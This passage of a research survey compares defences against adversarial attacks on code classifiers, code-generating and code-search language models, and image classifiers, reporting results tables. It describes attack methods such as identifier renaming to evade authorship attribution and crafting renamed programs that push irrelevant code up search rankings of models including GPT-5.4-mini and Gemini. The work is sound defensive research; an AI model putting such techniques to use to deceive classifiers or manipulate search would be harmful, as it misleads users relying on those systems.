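A developer can also remove a stylistic habit from every program instead of training the network to ignore it. The normaliser of Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues turns every for loop into a while loop, replaces C-style printing with `cout`, writes true and false as numbers and deletes unused functions. It applies these rules to the training programs and to each new program before classification. If an attacker has turned a while loop into a for loop, the normaliser turns it back. Each rule lowers a count, such as the number of for loops, so the process must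 eventually stop.

The normaliser covers 35 of the 42 edit options in Quiring and colleagues' attack. It leaves names unchanged, because standardising them could obscure the real author. It also does not handle inlining, which copies a function's body to the place that calls it, because this is hard to do safely when several files use the function.

The next table gives accuracy on the contest C++ programs for Abuhamad's network and for a random forest from earlier research. All the attacks use tree search. The adaptive attack starts from the normalised program and uses only the seven edits that the normaliser does not undo.

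| Attack | Network, ordinary | Network, normalised | Network, adversarial fine-tuning | Forest, ordinary | Forest, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 90.4 | 76.1 |
| The 35 covered edits | 21.1 | 73.7 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 72.3 |
| All 42 edits | 0.9 | 71.5 | 25.1 | 0.8 | 70.2 |
| Adaptive, 7 edits | 21.1 | 49.9 | 26.2 | 10.2 | 37.3 |

Normalisation lowered clean accuracy by 9.7 points for the network and 14.3 for the forest, but raised accuracy under the full attack from about 1% to more than 70%. The latter figure overstates robustness, because the adaptive attack reduced the normalised network's accuracy to 49.9% using only edits that are also available to the full attack. The full attack was apparently weaker because the normaliser reversed many of its edits.

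Any model that resists these edits must lose some clean accuracy. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues proved that normalisation and ideal adversarial training have the same best possible robust accuracy when the attacker can reverse every edit. The large difference between them in the table must therefore come from imperfect training, especially the difficulty of finding the worst edits.

Training from scratch with a new attack at every step would have been too slow, so they started adversarial training from their ordinary network, pre-trained on the same task, attacked it once per epoch and shortened the attack's search. After ten epochs, the network was right about 60% of the time under this weaker attack, but only 25.1% of the time under the full one. This training took more than 20 days, while normalising the whole dataset took less than 12 hours.

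This fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 11.7 points. In Li, Chen and colleagues' experiment with the same network and dataset, mixing tree-search programs into training raised it by 4.4 points. The difference should not be attributed to the pre-trained start, because the fine-tuning seems to have used only altered programs, while mixing keeps the clean ones.

### Fine-tuned language models

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) applied adversarial fine-tuning to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also learned how data flows through programs. Both had general pre-training and then ordinary fine-tuning on the attribution task. The data was 660 Python files from Google Code Jam, with a fifth held back for testing.

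Their attack, ALERT, renames local variables. Like Yin and colleagues' MIST, it targets the names that most affect the classifier's confidence and takes replacements from a language model. It uses a genetic algorithm only if changing the names one after another fails. For the defence, they attacked the training programs, added at most one altered version of each to the original training set, and fine-tuned the classifiers again.

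| Measure (%) | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before the defence | 90.35 | 89.48 |
| ALERT's success before the defence | 35.78 | 61.47 |
| Accuracy on those adversarial examples after the defence | 87.36 | 96.21 |
| Clean accuracy after the defence | Not reported | Not reported |

The very large apparent improvement was measured on examples found by attacking the original models, as with CodeGPTSensor+. The test set had only 132 files, and the two accuracies were calculated from about 40 and 70 programs. Fine-tuned CodeBERT scored lower on examples from another renaming attack, at 63.89%. Without clean accuracy after the defence, we cannot tell from this experiment whether starting from a pre-trained model avoids the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

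A later attack, GraphCodeAttack, makes training programs easier to obtain because it needs neither a full attack on the training data nor any output from the target model. *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) reports that fine-tuning with it improved robustness about as much as fine-tuning with ALERT. This result is in some tension with the 2023 comparison's finding that adversarial examples matter more than merely perturbed ones, though the result also covers two tasks besides attribution.

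Dipongkor and colleagues tested a wider range of language models but applied no defence. They used GPT-4o to make 28 kinds of edits to programs from LeetCode, a site where people submit solutions to programming problems. They kept a rewrite only if it still passed LeetCode's tests and their own parser confirmed that it contained only the requested edit. They kept 35,498 of the 114,016 rewrites. The table gives each model's size, its clean accuracy on the LeetCode data and the attack success rate.

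| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PbNN, from random weights | Not stated | 32 | 42.2 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60 | 17.8 |
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66 | 15.7 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 66 | 17.9 |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 66 | 16.6 |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74 | 28.7 |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 69 | 56.6 |

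Apart from Code Llama, the language models were more accurate and harder to fool than PbNN. But GPT-4o's edits were not tailored to fool a particular classifier, and each rewrite contained only one kind of edit. When Dipongkor and colleagues attacked the five smaller language models, ALERT succeeded 67% to 80% of the time, compared with 18% to 25% for GPT-4o's renaming. Pre-training may protect a classifier against ordinary changes in style but leave it vulnerable to an attacker who searches for names that fool it.

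### Prompted language models

General-purpose language models can compare coding styles without training on the programmers being compared. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave several models pairs of C++ programs and asked whether the same person had written both. The best two, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 2024), were right about 88% to 89% of the time on unaltered pairs with their best prompts. When one program in each pair had been altered by tree search or RoPGen's rewriting, their accuracy was between 53.5% and 65.5%, depending on the prompt and the attack. Warning the models about possible disguises raised the best result to 70%.

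Choi and colleagues conclude that these models seem to resist attacks better than traditional classifiers do. The comparison is unfair because the models answered a yes-or-no question, where guessing is right 50% of the time, while the classifiers chose among 204 possible authors, where guessing is right about 0.5% of the time. The altered programs were also designed to deceive traditional classifiers, not GPT-4o or Gemini.

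Hiding a program's authorship fooled the models more often than imitating another author did. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o recognised 84 of 100 clean pairs by the same author, but only 32 of 100 after tree search had disguised one of the programs. For pairs by different authors, it was right 92 times on clean code and 88 times when one program imitated the other's author. Gemini recognised only 12 to 32 of 100 disguised pairs before any warning. Both models resisted imitation fairly well, partly because they tended to answer "different", which is the correct answer for every imitation pair.

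### Pre-training, size or architecture

Size probably doesn't explain the language models' advantage over PbNN. Among the models that Dipongkor and colleagues fine-tuned in full, the larger ones were easier to fool. This was still true when the researchers counted only programs that all the language models had attributed correctly. Code Llama fits the pattern too, but they could train only 0.24% of its weights, which may be why it did poorly. The larger models also differ from the smaller ones in architecture and pre-training data.

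Dipongkor and colleagues suggest that robustness depends on how many kinds of evidence a model uses. They estimated how much each token influenced the models' predictions. The four smallest language models relied on many parts of the code, while PbNN relied mainly on comments and preprocessor lines, such as those that include libraries. Deleting the comments would therefore remove much of PbNN's evidence but little of CodeBERT's. This explanation is plausible, but CodeBERT might use more kinds of evidence because of either its pre-training or its architecture.

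The clearest evidence about pre-training comes from the two ContraBERT models, which have the same architecture and size as CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT but had additional contrastive pre-training on altered programs. The additional pre-training lowered the attack success rate by 2.1 and 1.3 points, with a greater benefit for edits like those used in pre-training, such as renaming. Clean accuracy on LeetCode rose by 6 points for the CodeBERT version and stayed the same for the GraphCodeBERT version. Contrastive pre-training therefore seems to improve robustness slightly without reducing clean accuracy on this dataset, but the comparison is between two kinds of pre-training and includes no model trained from random weights.

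None of these studies tests the same defence on both a language model with general pre-training and a network without it. RoPGen and normalisation protected older classifiers, and ALERT's adversarial fine-tuning protected CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The 2023 comparison of training methods included Abuhamad's network, but its pre-training was probably on the same task. Dipongkor and colleagues left RoPGen out of their study because it was difficult to reproduce in their setting.

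The missing comparison between adversarial training from a pre-trained model and from scratch looks feasible, because RoPGen's rewriting needs only the programs and samples of other authors' code. The same altered Java files could be used to train CodeBERT's architecture once from its published weights and once from random weights.

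## Other code tasks: the same defence with and without pre-training

Giving the same adversarial training to a pre-trained model and a randomly initialised one is the most direct way to measure what pre-training adds. Jia and colleagues did this for summarisation, where their pre-trained recurrent network lost more clean accuracy. On other code tasks, most studies have defended only one of the two kinds of model. One study attacked both kinds but defended only networks without general pre-training, and several others defended only pre-trained models.

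### Robustness before any defence

*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) introduced CARROT, a set of tools for attacking and retraining code classifiers. The study tested CodeBERT and six networks without general pre-training. The tasks were to identify which of 104 programming problems a program solves, to tell whether two programs do the same job (clone detection), and to predict whether a contest submission is correct or fails in one of three ways.

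CARROT's renaming attack improves the altered program step by step. At each step it takes a name s from the program, such as a variable or function name, and scores each possible replacement t by

(e(t) − e(s)) / ‖e(t) − e(s)‖ · ∂L/∂e(s)

where e is a name's embedding and L is the loss. The score estimates how fast the loss would rise on a move from the old name towards the new one. CARROT then runs the classifier on the best candidates, usually 40, and keeps the one that makes the correct answer least probable. It stops when the classifier makes a mistake or the allowed number of steps runs out. A separate attack inserts or deletes dead code such as `if(false);` at random places, because inserting a statement has no gradient.

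Each attack also has a simpler random version, which proposes one random edit at a time and keeps it only if it makes the correct answer less probable. The table gives the models' clean scores and the average percentage of the score that these random versions removed.

| Model | Clean accuracy, 104 problems | Clean F1, contest submissions | Loss from random renaming (%) | Loss from random dead code (%) |
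|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (recurrent) | 93.8 | 72.6 | 66.1 | 40.7 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 95.6 | 73.9 | 60.0 | 34.0 |
| ASTNN (syntax trees) | 98.0 | 75.0 | 45.7 | 29.9 |
| LSCNN (convolutional) | 94.9 | 77.0 | 51.9 | 45.1 |
| TBCNN (syntax trees) | 90.6 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 12.5 |
| CodeBERT | 96.9 | 76.2 | 61.6 | 25.1 |

CodeBERT came second on clean code in both tasks but only fourth of the six under random renaming. The comparison is slightly unfair to it, because its average leaves out clone detection, where the other models tended to be more robust. (CodeBERT had learned to call almost every pair of programs different. This made it right about 93% of the time, because only about one pair in 15 was a match, but it found no matches at all.)

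Gradient-guided renaming removed more than 90% of CodeBERT's F1. The study still estimated that CodeBERT was more robust than LSCNN and TBCNN, and suggested that its size and larger training corpus were responsible. That is possible, but the architectures also differ, and CodeBERT lost more than LSCNN under random renaming. So general pre-training gives no clear protection here.

*An Extensive Study on Pre-trained Models for Program Understanding and Generation* (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) attacked eight pre-trained models after ordinary fine-tuning. Its random attack picks variables at random, tries several random new names for each, and keeps the version that does the most damage. The table shows the attack's effect on detecting defects in code (accuracy) and summarising code (BLEU).

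| Model | Parameters (millions) | Defects, clean | Defects, attacked | Summaries, clean | Summaries, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 125 | 63.7 | 22.7 | 18.7 | 2.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 | 63.4 | 6.5 | 19.1 | 1.3 |
| ContraCode | 23 | 58.4 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 3.4 |
| CodeGPT | 124 | 63.5 | 34.8 | 14.8 | 3.4 |
| PLBART | 140 | 60.8 | 12.6 | 19.0 | 1.6 |
| CodeTrans | 220 | 63.0 | 18.9 | 20.4 | 4.6 |
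| CoTexT | 220 | 61.5 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 5.6 |
| CodeT5 | 220 | 63.6 | 26.1 | 20.4 | 4.9 |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that renaming a local variable at random did not hurt code2seq at all, which seems to contradict these results. They made only one random choice per program, though. The attack on the eight models also picked variables and candidate names at random, but it queried the defect detectors about 130 times per program and kept the worst result. With about 580 queries, the same approach lowered CodeBERT's accuracy further, to 13.9%.

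The kind of pre-training seems to matter a good deal. GraphCodeBERT is the same size as CodeBERT and about as accurate on clean code, but it kept far less of its accuracy under attack. Zeng, Tan and colleagues had expected the reverse, because GraphCodeBERT also learned how data flows through programs. They found that its first layer gave about 90% of its attention to the ordinary program text and little to the data flow.

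ContraCode did worst on defects even though its pre-training used altered versions of the same program. But it's by far the smallest model, so this result is weak evidence against that kind of pre-training. In Dipongkor and colleagues' authorship experiments, the similar ContraBERT models were slightly harder to fool than the models they extended.

Zeng, Tan and colleagues compared the eight models with specialised networks that had no pre-training, but only on clean code. The best pre-trained model detected defects with 63.7% accuracy, against 57.0% for the specialised network. For code summaries, the ranking depended on the dataset. Rencos, which retrieves similar code to help write a summary, scored lower than most of the pre-trained models on one dataset (15.3 BLEU against 20.4 for the best) and higher than all of them on another (29.0 against 26.6 for the best). The researchers suspected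 that the second dataset's training data contained many near-copies of its test programs, which would favour a model that looks up similar code.

### Retraining ordinary networks and pre-trained ones

CARROT's defence trains with a composite loss on clean and adversarial programs, and periodically regenerates the adversarial ones by attacking the current model. The CARROT study attacked only a random sample of the training programs, at most 4,000 of about 41,600 on the task with 104 problems. Attacking a full training set of that size could take five days, and earlier research had found that clean accuracy first rises and then falls as the share of adversarial programs grows.

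The study retrained only the LSTM and ASTNN, on problem recognition and clone detection. For the LSTM on problem recognition, the share of test programs that withstood the attacks rose nearly fourteenfold, from 1.4% to 19.4%, but the attacks still succeeded on about four in five programs. The average improvement across both networks and both tasks was 5.3-fold.

Retraining against renaming alone gave little protection against inserted statements. In one case, the LSTM's performance on clone detection under the dead-code attack fell to 87% of its previous level. This fits the recommendation in the 2023 comparison of training methods, which was to include many types of transformation.

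This defence was not applied to CodeBERT, so CARROT does not show whether a pre-trained model would have gained more. The nearest counterpart is SPACE, which Li, Wu and Zhao (2022) applied to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT during fine-tuning in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*.

SPACE shifts the embeddings of existing names in whatever direction raises the loss, rather than searching for a harmful new name. The shifted embedding usually matches no real word, so the result can't be written as a real program, but the search is much easier because embeddings can change by any amount. Researchers had already used this technique on ordinary text, and Li, Wu and Zhao adapted it to code by leaving the embeddings of keywords such as `for` unchanged and shifting every occurrence of a name by the same amount.

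Suppose a variable occurs twice, each embedding is just two numbers, and the loss has gradient (3, 0) at the first occurrence and (0, 4) at the second. With a step size of 0.1, the unrestricted method would shift the first occurrence by (0.06, 0) and the second by (0, 0.08), so one variable would now look like two. SPACE adds the gradients to get (3, 4), divides by the length of 5, and shifts both occurrences by (0.06, 0.08). In general, it repeats the update

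δ ← Π( δ + η · g / ‖g‖ )

where δ is the shift for one name, g the combined gradient and η the step size. Π shortens the shift if it has become longer than the budget ε.

After K such steps, SPACE averages the weight gradients from all K versions of the program and updates the model once. The shift starts at zero, so one of the K versions is the clean program. SPACE is therefore a form of min-max training with a composite loss that gives the clean term a weight of 1/K.

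The next table compares ways of fine-tuning GraphCodeBERT to detect defects. The attack is ALERT, the renaming attack that Yang and colleagues used on authorship models. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy (%) | ALERT's success (%) | Accuracy under ALERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.1 | 77.0 | 14.8 |
| Adding transformed programs | 63.5 | 75.9 | 15.3 |
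| Random shifts, all tokens | 64.4 | 74.8 | 16.3 |
| Searched shifts, all tokens | 64.5 | 73.5 | 17.1 |
| Random shifts, names only | 65.1 | 69.5 | 19.8 |
| SPACE (searched shifts, names only) | 66.1 | 65.9 | 22.6 |

SPACE raised clean accuracy by about 2 points and accuracy under attack by nearly 8. CodeBERT's clean accuracy rose by more, from 62.1% to 66.0%. But random shifts provided about half of GraphCodeBERT's gain in clean accuracy and most of its gain in robustness, as long as they followed the two restrictions. Random shifts of names also worked better than shifts of every token found by search. For this model, choosing what to alter mattered more than finding the worst alteration, contrary to what the 2023 comparison of training methods would suggest.

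Li, Wu and Zhao also tested SPACE on code search, where the model ranks programs by how well they match a written query. The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the correct program's position. On a scale of 100, a model scores 100 if the correct program always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The table gives averages over six programming languages. The altered programs combine three of the most damaging transformations from Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments.

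| Model | Clean MRR, ordinary | Clean MRR, SPACE | Altered MRR, ordinary | Altered MRR, SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 69.3 | 70.2 | 63.8 | 68.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.3 | 72.4 | 64.7 | 70.3 |

Both scores rose again, though this test is easier than ALERT because it uses the same altered programs for every model. GraphCodeBERT gained slightly more than CodeBERT here but less in clean accuracy on defect detection, so the model with richer pre-training did not consistently benefit more.

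Li, Wu and Zhao present SPACE as avoiding the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Their results support this for two models with general pre-training, but they did not train the same architecture from random weights. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' randomly initialised sequence model also improved on both clean and attacked code, so a model can improve on both without pre-training.

The sizes of the gains under the two defences can't be fairly compared. The LSTM's robustness rose by 18 points under CARROT's defence and GraphCodeBERT's by about 8 under SPACE, but the LSTM's task had 104 possible answers, GraphCodeBERT's had two, and the attacks were different.

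### Models that write code

When a model writes code, an attacker can alter the request instead of a program. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues studied this with five pre-trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, all small and old by the standards of 2026. They trained one of the five, CodeLlama, at two levels of numerical precision and counted it as two base models, making six in total. They fine-tuned each base model separately on 33 datasets, one with clean requests and 32 with altered ones, to produce 198 fine-tuned models.

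The alterations included typos, case changes, synonyms, shifts into the past or future tense, and translation into another language and back, while the answers stayed the same.

Pass@1 is the share of programming problems for which the model's first answer passes all the tests. Relative degradation is the proportion of this score that the model loses when the requests are altered:

(Pass@1 on clean requests − Pass@1 on altered requests) / Pass@1 on clean requests

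The table covers 161 Python problems. Each cell gives the results for the base model, the model fine-tuned on clean requests, and the model fine-tuned on altered requests, in that order. For example, before any fine-tuning, CodeLlama at full precision solved 28.7% of problems from clean requests and 3.2% from altered ones, a relative degradation of 89%.

| Model | Pass@1, clean requests (%) | Pass@1, altered requests (%) | Relative degradation (%) |
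|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, 1 billion | 15.3 / 21.3 / 20.2 | 3.0 / 17.9 / 17.7 | 80.4 / 16.0 / 12.4 |
| StarCoder, 3 billion | 20.2 / 25.3 / 24.3 | 3.1 / 23.6 / 23.8 | 84.7 / 6.7 / 2.1 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 14.3 / 13.8 / 14.2 | 4.7 / 14.3 / 14.7 | 67.1 / −3.6 / −3.5 |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion, full precision | 28.7 / 35.4 / 33.0 | 3.2 / 25.4 / 29.3 | 88.9 / 28.3 / 11.2 |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion, half precision | 28.6 / 37.9 / 37.5 | 3.1 / 31.3 / 33.0 | 89.2 / 17.4 / 12.0 |
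| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 49.4 / 51.5 / 50.0 | 20.2 / 45.2 / 42.4 | 59.1 / 12.2 / 15.2 |
| Mean | 26.1 / 30.9 / 29.9 | 6.2 / 26.3 / 26.8 | 78.2 / 12.8 / 8.2 |

Nearly all the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the average score on altered requests from 6.2% to 26.3%, perhaps because the base models had little practice in following instructions of any kind. Including altered requests in the training data added another half point, which is less than one problem out of 161, and lowered the score on clean requests by about one point.

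Relative degradation makes this last step look more useful than it was, because the measure also improves when the clean score gets worse. The smaller StarCoder did slightly worse on both clean and altered requests after training on altered data, yet its relative degradation improved from 16.0% to 12.4%. The method's best result was with CodeLlama at full precision, whose share of problems solved rose 3.9 points with altered requests but fell 2.4 points with clean ones. DeepSeek-Coder got worse on every measure.

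Liu and colleagues varied the share of altered requests from 0% to 100% to find the best mixture, using three random samples for most mixtures. They recommend 50% to 70%. Across all shares tested, clean Pass@1 fell by less than 5 points, while relative degradation fell by up to 20 points, as it did for CodeLlama at 70%. Shares below 30% added little robustness, and shares of 90% or more reduced clean accuracy more. The results did not follow a smooth curve, so the recommended range is only approximate.

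When 60% of requests were altered, doubling the training set from about 30,000 examples reduced relative degradation by a further 25% to 35% in four of the six models and left clean scores stable. Tripling it generally brought no further benefit.

These alterations follow fixed recipes and were not chosen to do the most harm to a particular model, so the altered requests are perturbed examples rather than adversarial ones. The test requests were altered using the same recipes as the training requests. An attacker who searched for harmful wording would probably do more damage. All the models had general pre-training, so the experiment compares kinds of fine-tuning data rather than starting points.

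### Code search and attacks on the finished model

*Vulnerable Code Search*, from August 2026, tests fine-tuned models against an attack that actively searches for their weaknesses. The attacker takes a program unrelated to a query and renames its variables and functions until the search model ranks it highly. For each replacement word, the attack uses the gradient to estimate how much the word would raise the program's similarity to the query, and adds a bonus if the word resembles one in the query.

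The attack needs the weights of only one small model, CodeT5+, because it also works on other models. When the researchers altered 10% of the irrelevant programs for each query, CodeT5+'s MRR fell from 74.1 to 1.8. The MRR of Voyage-code-3, a commercial model whose weights they never used, fell from 87.1 to 9.5. This setting is harsh because the attacker prepares dozens of programs for every query. When 20 queries shared one collection of 500 programs and the attacker altered only one program to target each query, CodeT5+'s MRR fell from 79.0 to 40.8.

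General-purpose language models were also vulnerable, though less so. The researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the function that matched a description, and altered two of the wrong options. On C++ code, accuracy fell from 92% to 70% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 92% to 72% for Gemini. Evidently, even much larger models with far more pre-training can still rely on misleading names.

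The researchers defended CodeT5+ by fine-tuning it with the altered programs as examples of wrong answers, either alone or mixed with batches of ordinary training data. The table shows how much each attack raised the similarity between a query and an irrelevant program, on a scale where identical embeddings score 100. The old attack targets the original CodeT5+ and the new one targets the model in that row, so the two are the same for the original model.

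| CodeT5+ version | Clean MRR | Correct program in top five (%) | Rise in similarity, old attack | Rise in similarity, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4 | 88.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| Fine-tuned on altered programs only | 34.1 | 42.6 | −22.7 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuned on a mixture | 72.3 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 34.7 |

Fine-tuning on the mixture preserved search quality and cut the old attack's effect by 90%, but the new attack recovered most of that effect. In the original model, correct programs were on average 33.6 points more similar to the query than irrelevant ones, so a rise of 34.7 points would close a gap of that size. The model fine-tuned only on altered programs resisted the new attack, but it was poor at search.

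Adversarial fine-tuning of a pre-trained model did not avoid the trade-off here, whereas SPACE seemed to avoid it on the same kind of task. The tests may explain this difference as much as the methods do, because SPACE's code-search test used edits that did not target the finished model. The same doubt applies to the results for CodeGPTSensor+ and for the CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues retrained with ALERT.

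## Image classifiers: random weights against ordinary pre-trained weights

Several studies of image classifiers adversarially train the same network, or nearly the same one, from random weights and from ordinary pre-trained weights. Most of the code studies lack this comparison. The networks that start from pre-trained weights usually reach higher clean and robust accuracy. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the weights themselves, because these networks have nearly always had more training in total.

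### Ordinary training first, on the same images

Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020), in *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, trained classifiers normally and then fine-tuned them on adversarial images for only ten epochs. Both stages used the same dataset, so this was same-task pre-training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started low, rose over the first few epochs and then fell quickly. They wanted the low start to preserve what the network had learned from clean images, and the quick fall to end training before the network overfitted.

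The table compares this with min-max training from random weights. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The attack is 20-step PGD, with ε = 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Starting weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Adversarial training (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 87.3 | 45.8 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same-task pre-training | 88.2 | 51.7 | 8 |
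| CIFAR-100 | Random | 62.0 | 20.5 | About 83 |
| CIFAR-100 | Same-task pre-training | 68.2 | 23.3 | 8 |
| ImageNet | Random | 68.0 | 45.0 | About 280 |
| ImageNet | Same-task pre-training | 69.5 | 43.0 | 32 |

Starting from pre-trained weights gave better results than starting from random weights on everything except robustness on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, where an ordinary network was 82% accurate, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 14 points when it started from pre-trained weights, compared with 20 points when it started from random weights.

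The times evidently leave out the ordinary training, which took roughly another 12.5 hours on CIFAR-100. The two stages together therefore take about a quarter as long as training from random weights, not a tenth. For ImageNet, Jeddi and colleagues used a publicly available network, so a developer in their position would save most of the 280 hours.

Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the short schedule. In a long adversarial run that Jeddi and colleagues plotted, accuracy on attacked test images peaked early and then declined, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. When they fine-tuned one pre-trained network with several learning-rate schedules, the schedules that held the rate steady longest gave the lowest clean and robust accuracy on test images. A randomly initialized network might therefore have done better if its learning rate had fallen faster or if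 training had stopped at the peak.

Their own CIFAR-10 results give slight evidence of this. ATTA, which carries adversarial images over from one epoch to the next, reached 85.7% clean and 51.0% robust accuracy from random weights in a little over two hours. That is almost the same robustness as fine-tuning gave, though the network was slightly deeper and the times may come from different machines.

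Another of their experiments suggests that the starting weights do matter. They fine-tuned a second ImageNet network in the same way as the first. It had the same architecture, but its ordinary training had also used a collection of around a billion images. It reached 74.5% clean accuracy and 50.5% robust accuracy, compared with 69.5% and 43.0% for the first network.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared the two starting points more closely. They adversarially trained each architecture on ImageNet for 50 epochs, using a two-step attack at ε = 4/255, from both random weights and weights from ordinary ImageNet training. The pre-training was again on the same task. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network, which slides small filters across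 the image, and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S is a compromise between the two. A ConvStem is a few small convolutional layers used in place of the layer that cuts up the image. The robust accuracies are measured with AutoAttack.

| Architecture | Clean, random start (%) | Clean, pre-trained (%) | Robust, random start (%) | Robust, pre-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 64.0 | 69.4 | 37.1 | 41.6 |
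| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | 64.2 | 69.1 | 37.6 | 42.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 60.5 | 68.0 | 31.7 | 38.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | 62.1 | 69.5 | 33.5 | 41.8 |
| ViT-S | 61.5 | 66.8 | 31.8 | 39.1 |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 62.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 44.3 |

Pre-training raised clean accuracy by 6.5 points on average and robust accuracy by 7.0. Adversarially trained networks were still less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained ones, but pre-training narrowed the gap. The three ConvStem networks were 79% to 81% accurate after ordinary training. Their accuracy was 8 to 12 points lower after adversarial training from those weights, and 15 to 19 points lower after adversarial training from random weights.

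Singh and colleagues measure computation in passes through the network per training image. A two-step attack and a weight update take three passes, so 50 epochs take 150. The pre-trained networks needed the same 150 passes plus all their ordinary training, which for the ConvStem networks included 100 more epochs of clean training starting from the public weights.

More computation and a better recipe might have helped the randomly initialized networks as much as pre-training did. In a table of earlier results, Singh and colleagues list a ConvNeXt-T by Debenedetti and colleagues with 71.6% clean and 44.4% robust accuracy. It apparently started from random weights and used 220 passes, a gradually rising budget and slightly more varied training images. Both accuracies are higher than those of the pre-trained ConvNeXt-T in the table above. The random start in the table above therefore seems to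 be a weak baseline, at least for ConvNeXt-T.

Pre-training also helped indirectly, by letting a ConvNeXt learn from heavily varied images. Developers often vary training images this way, for example by blending two together or erasing part of one. When Singh and colleagues tried it on a ConvNeXt from random weights, training failed. From pre-trained weights it worked, and ConvNeXt-T rose from 69.4% to 71.0% clean accuracy and from 41.6% to 46.5% robust accuracy, which is more robust than Debenedetti and colleagues' network. Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 then raised the two figures to 72.4% and 48.6%. ViT-S gained nothing from the heavier variation until it was also trained for longer.

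Weights from a larger dataset brought no further gain. Singh and colleagues tried networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images, and robust accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. This is hard to reconcile with the gain that Jeddi and colleagues saw from a billion images. The results differ possibly because Jeddi and colleagues fine-tuned for only ten epochs, which left the starting weights with more influence on the final model. Their much larger dataset may also have contributed to the gain.

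All these figures are now some way below the best results. Singh and colleagues' most robust network scored 57.3% under attack, and Bunzel lists ImageNet models that score up to 64% under the same perturbation limit.

*Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the first epochs of an adversarial run with ordinary ones and keeps the total number of epochs the same. It reports comparable or better robustness, higher clean accuracy and 8% to 25% less training computation. With a ten-step attack, an adversarial epoch takes eleven passes and an ordinary epoch takes one, so making a fifth of the epochs ordinary saves about 18% of the computation. Extra training cannot explain the pre-trained start's advantage here, because it gets less computation, so this study is the best evidence that ordinary training is a useful first stage.

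*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* gives a possible reason why random starts go wrong.<br>

This 2025 paper describes a network with special robust layers. Training with those layers from the start was unstable and lowered both clean and robust accuracy, which the paper attributes partly to large early weight updates. Training for 150 epochs with plain layers and then for 50 with the robust layers worked better. Because the two stages use different architectures, this is only indirect evidence about clean pre-training.

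### ImageNet weights for another task

The networks described so far could already do the task when adversarial training began. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead used general pre-training, starting from ImageNet weights and adversarially training on CIFAR-10. They trained ViT-B, a larger vision transformer, for 40 epochs with a ten-step attack at ε = 8/255. Adversarial training therefore took 440 passes per image from either random or pre-trained weights, and the pre-trained weights had also required training on ImageNet.

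Starting from ImageNet weights, ViT-B reached 85.5% clean accuracy and 48.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Pre-training added about 16 points of robust accuracy, which implies that the model starting from random weights reached roughly 32%. Mo and colleagues saw a similar pattern on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, but their pre-trained network had already learned to recognise those classes.

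The randomly initialised ViT-B did badly because it underfitted, whereas the problem in Jeddi and colleagues' experiments was overfitting. It classified only about 30% of attacked training images correctly, so more CIFAR-10 images would not obviously have helped. ImageNet-21k weights gave no more robustness than ordinary ImageNet weights. Both results suggest that pre-training helped mainly with optimisation. Mo and colleagues found that 80 epochs were no better than 40, but their standard networks were pre-trained, so a random start might still benefit from a longer run.

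Training from pre-trained weights sometimes failed too. Without gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient used in each update, the pre-trained ViT-B ended at 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing. ConViT-S, a transformer with some features of a convolutional network, did poorly even with clipping, at 54.0% clean and 30.6% robust accuracy.

Mo and colleagues largely solved this second problem by weakening the attack early in training. They removed the perturbation from randomly chosen patches of each image, starting with all patches and reducing the number to zero within at most 20 epochs. ConViT-S then reached 84.1% clean and 48.7% robust accuracy. The same change improved ViT-B by only about one point on each measure, so it helped most where training had been going wrong.

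### Late adaptation to a new task

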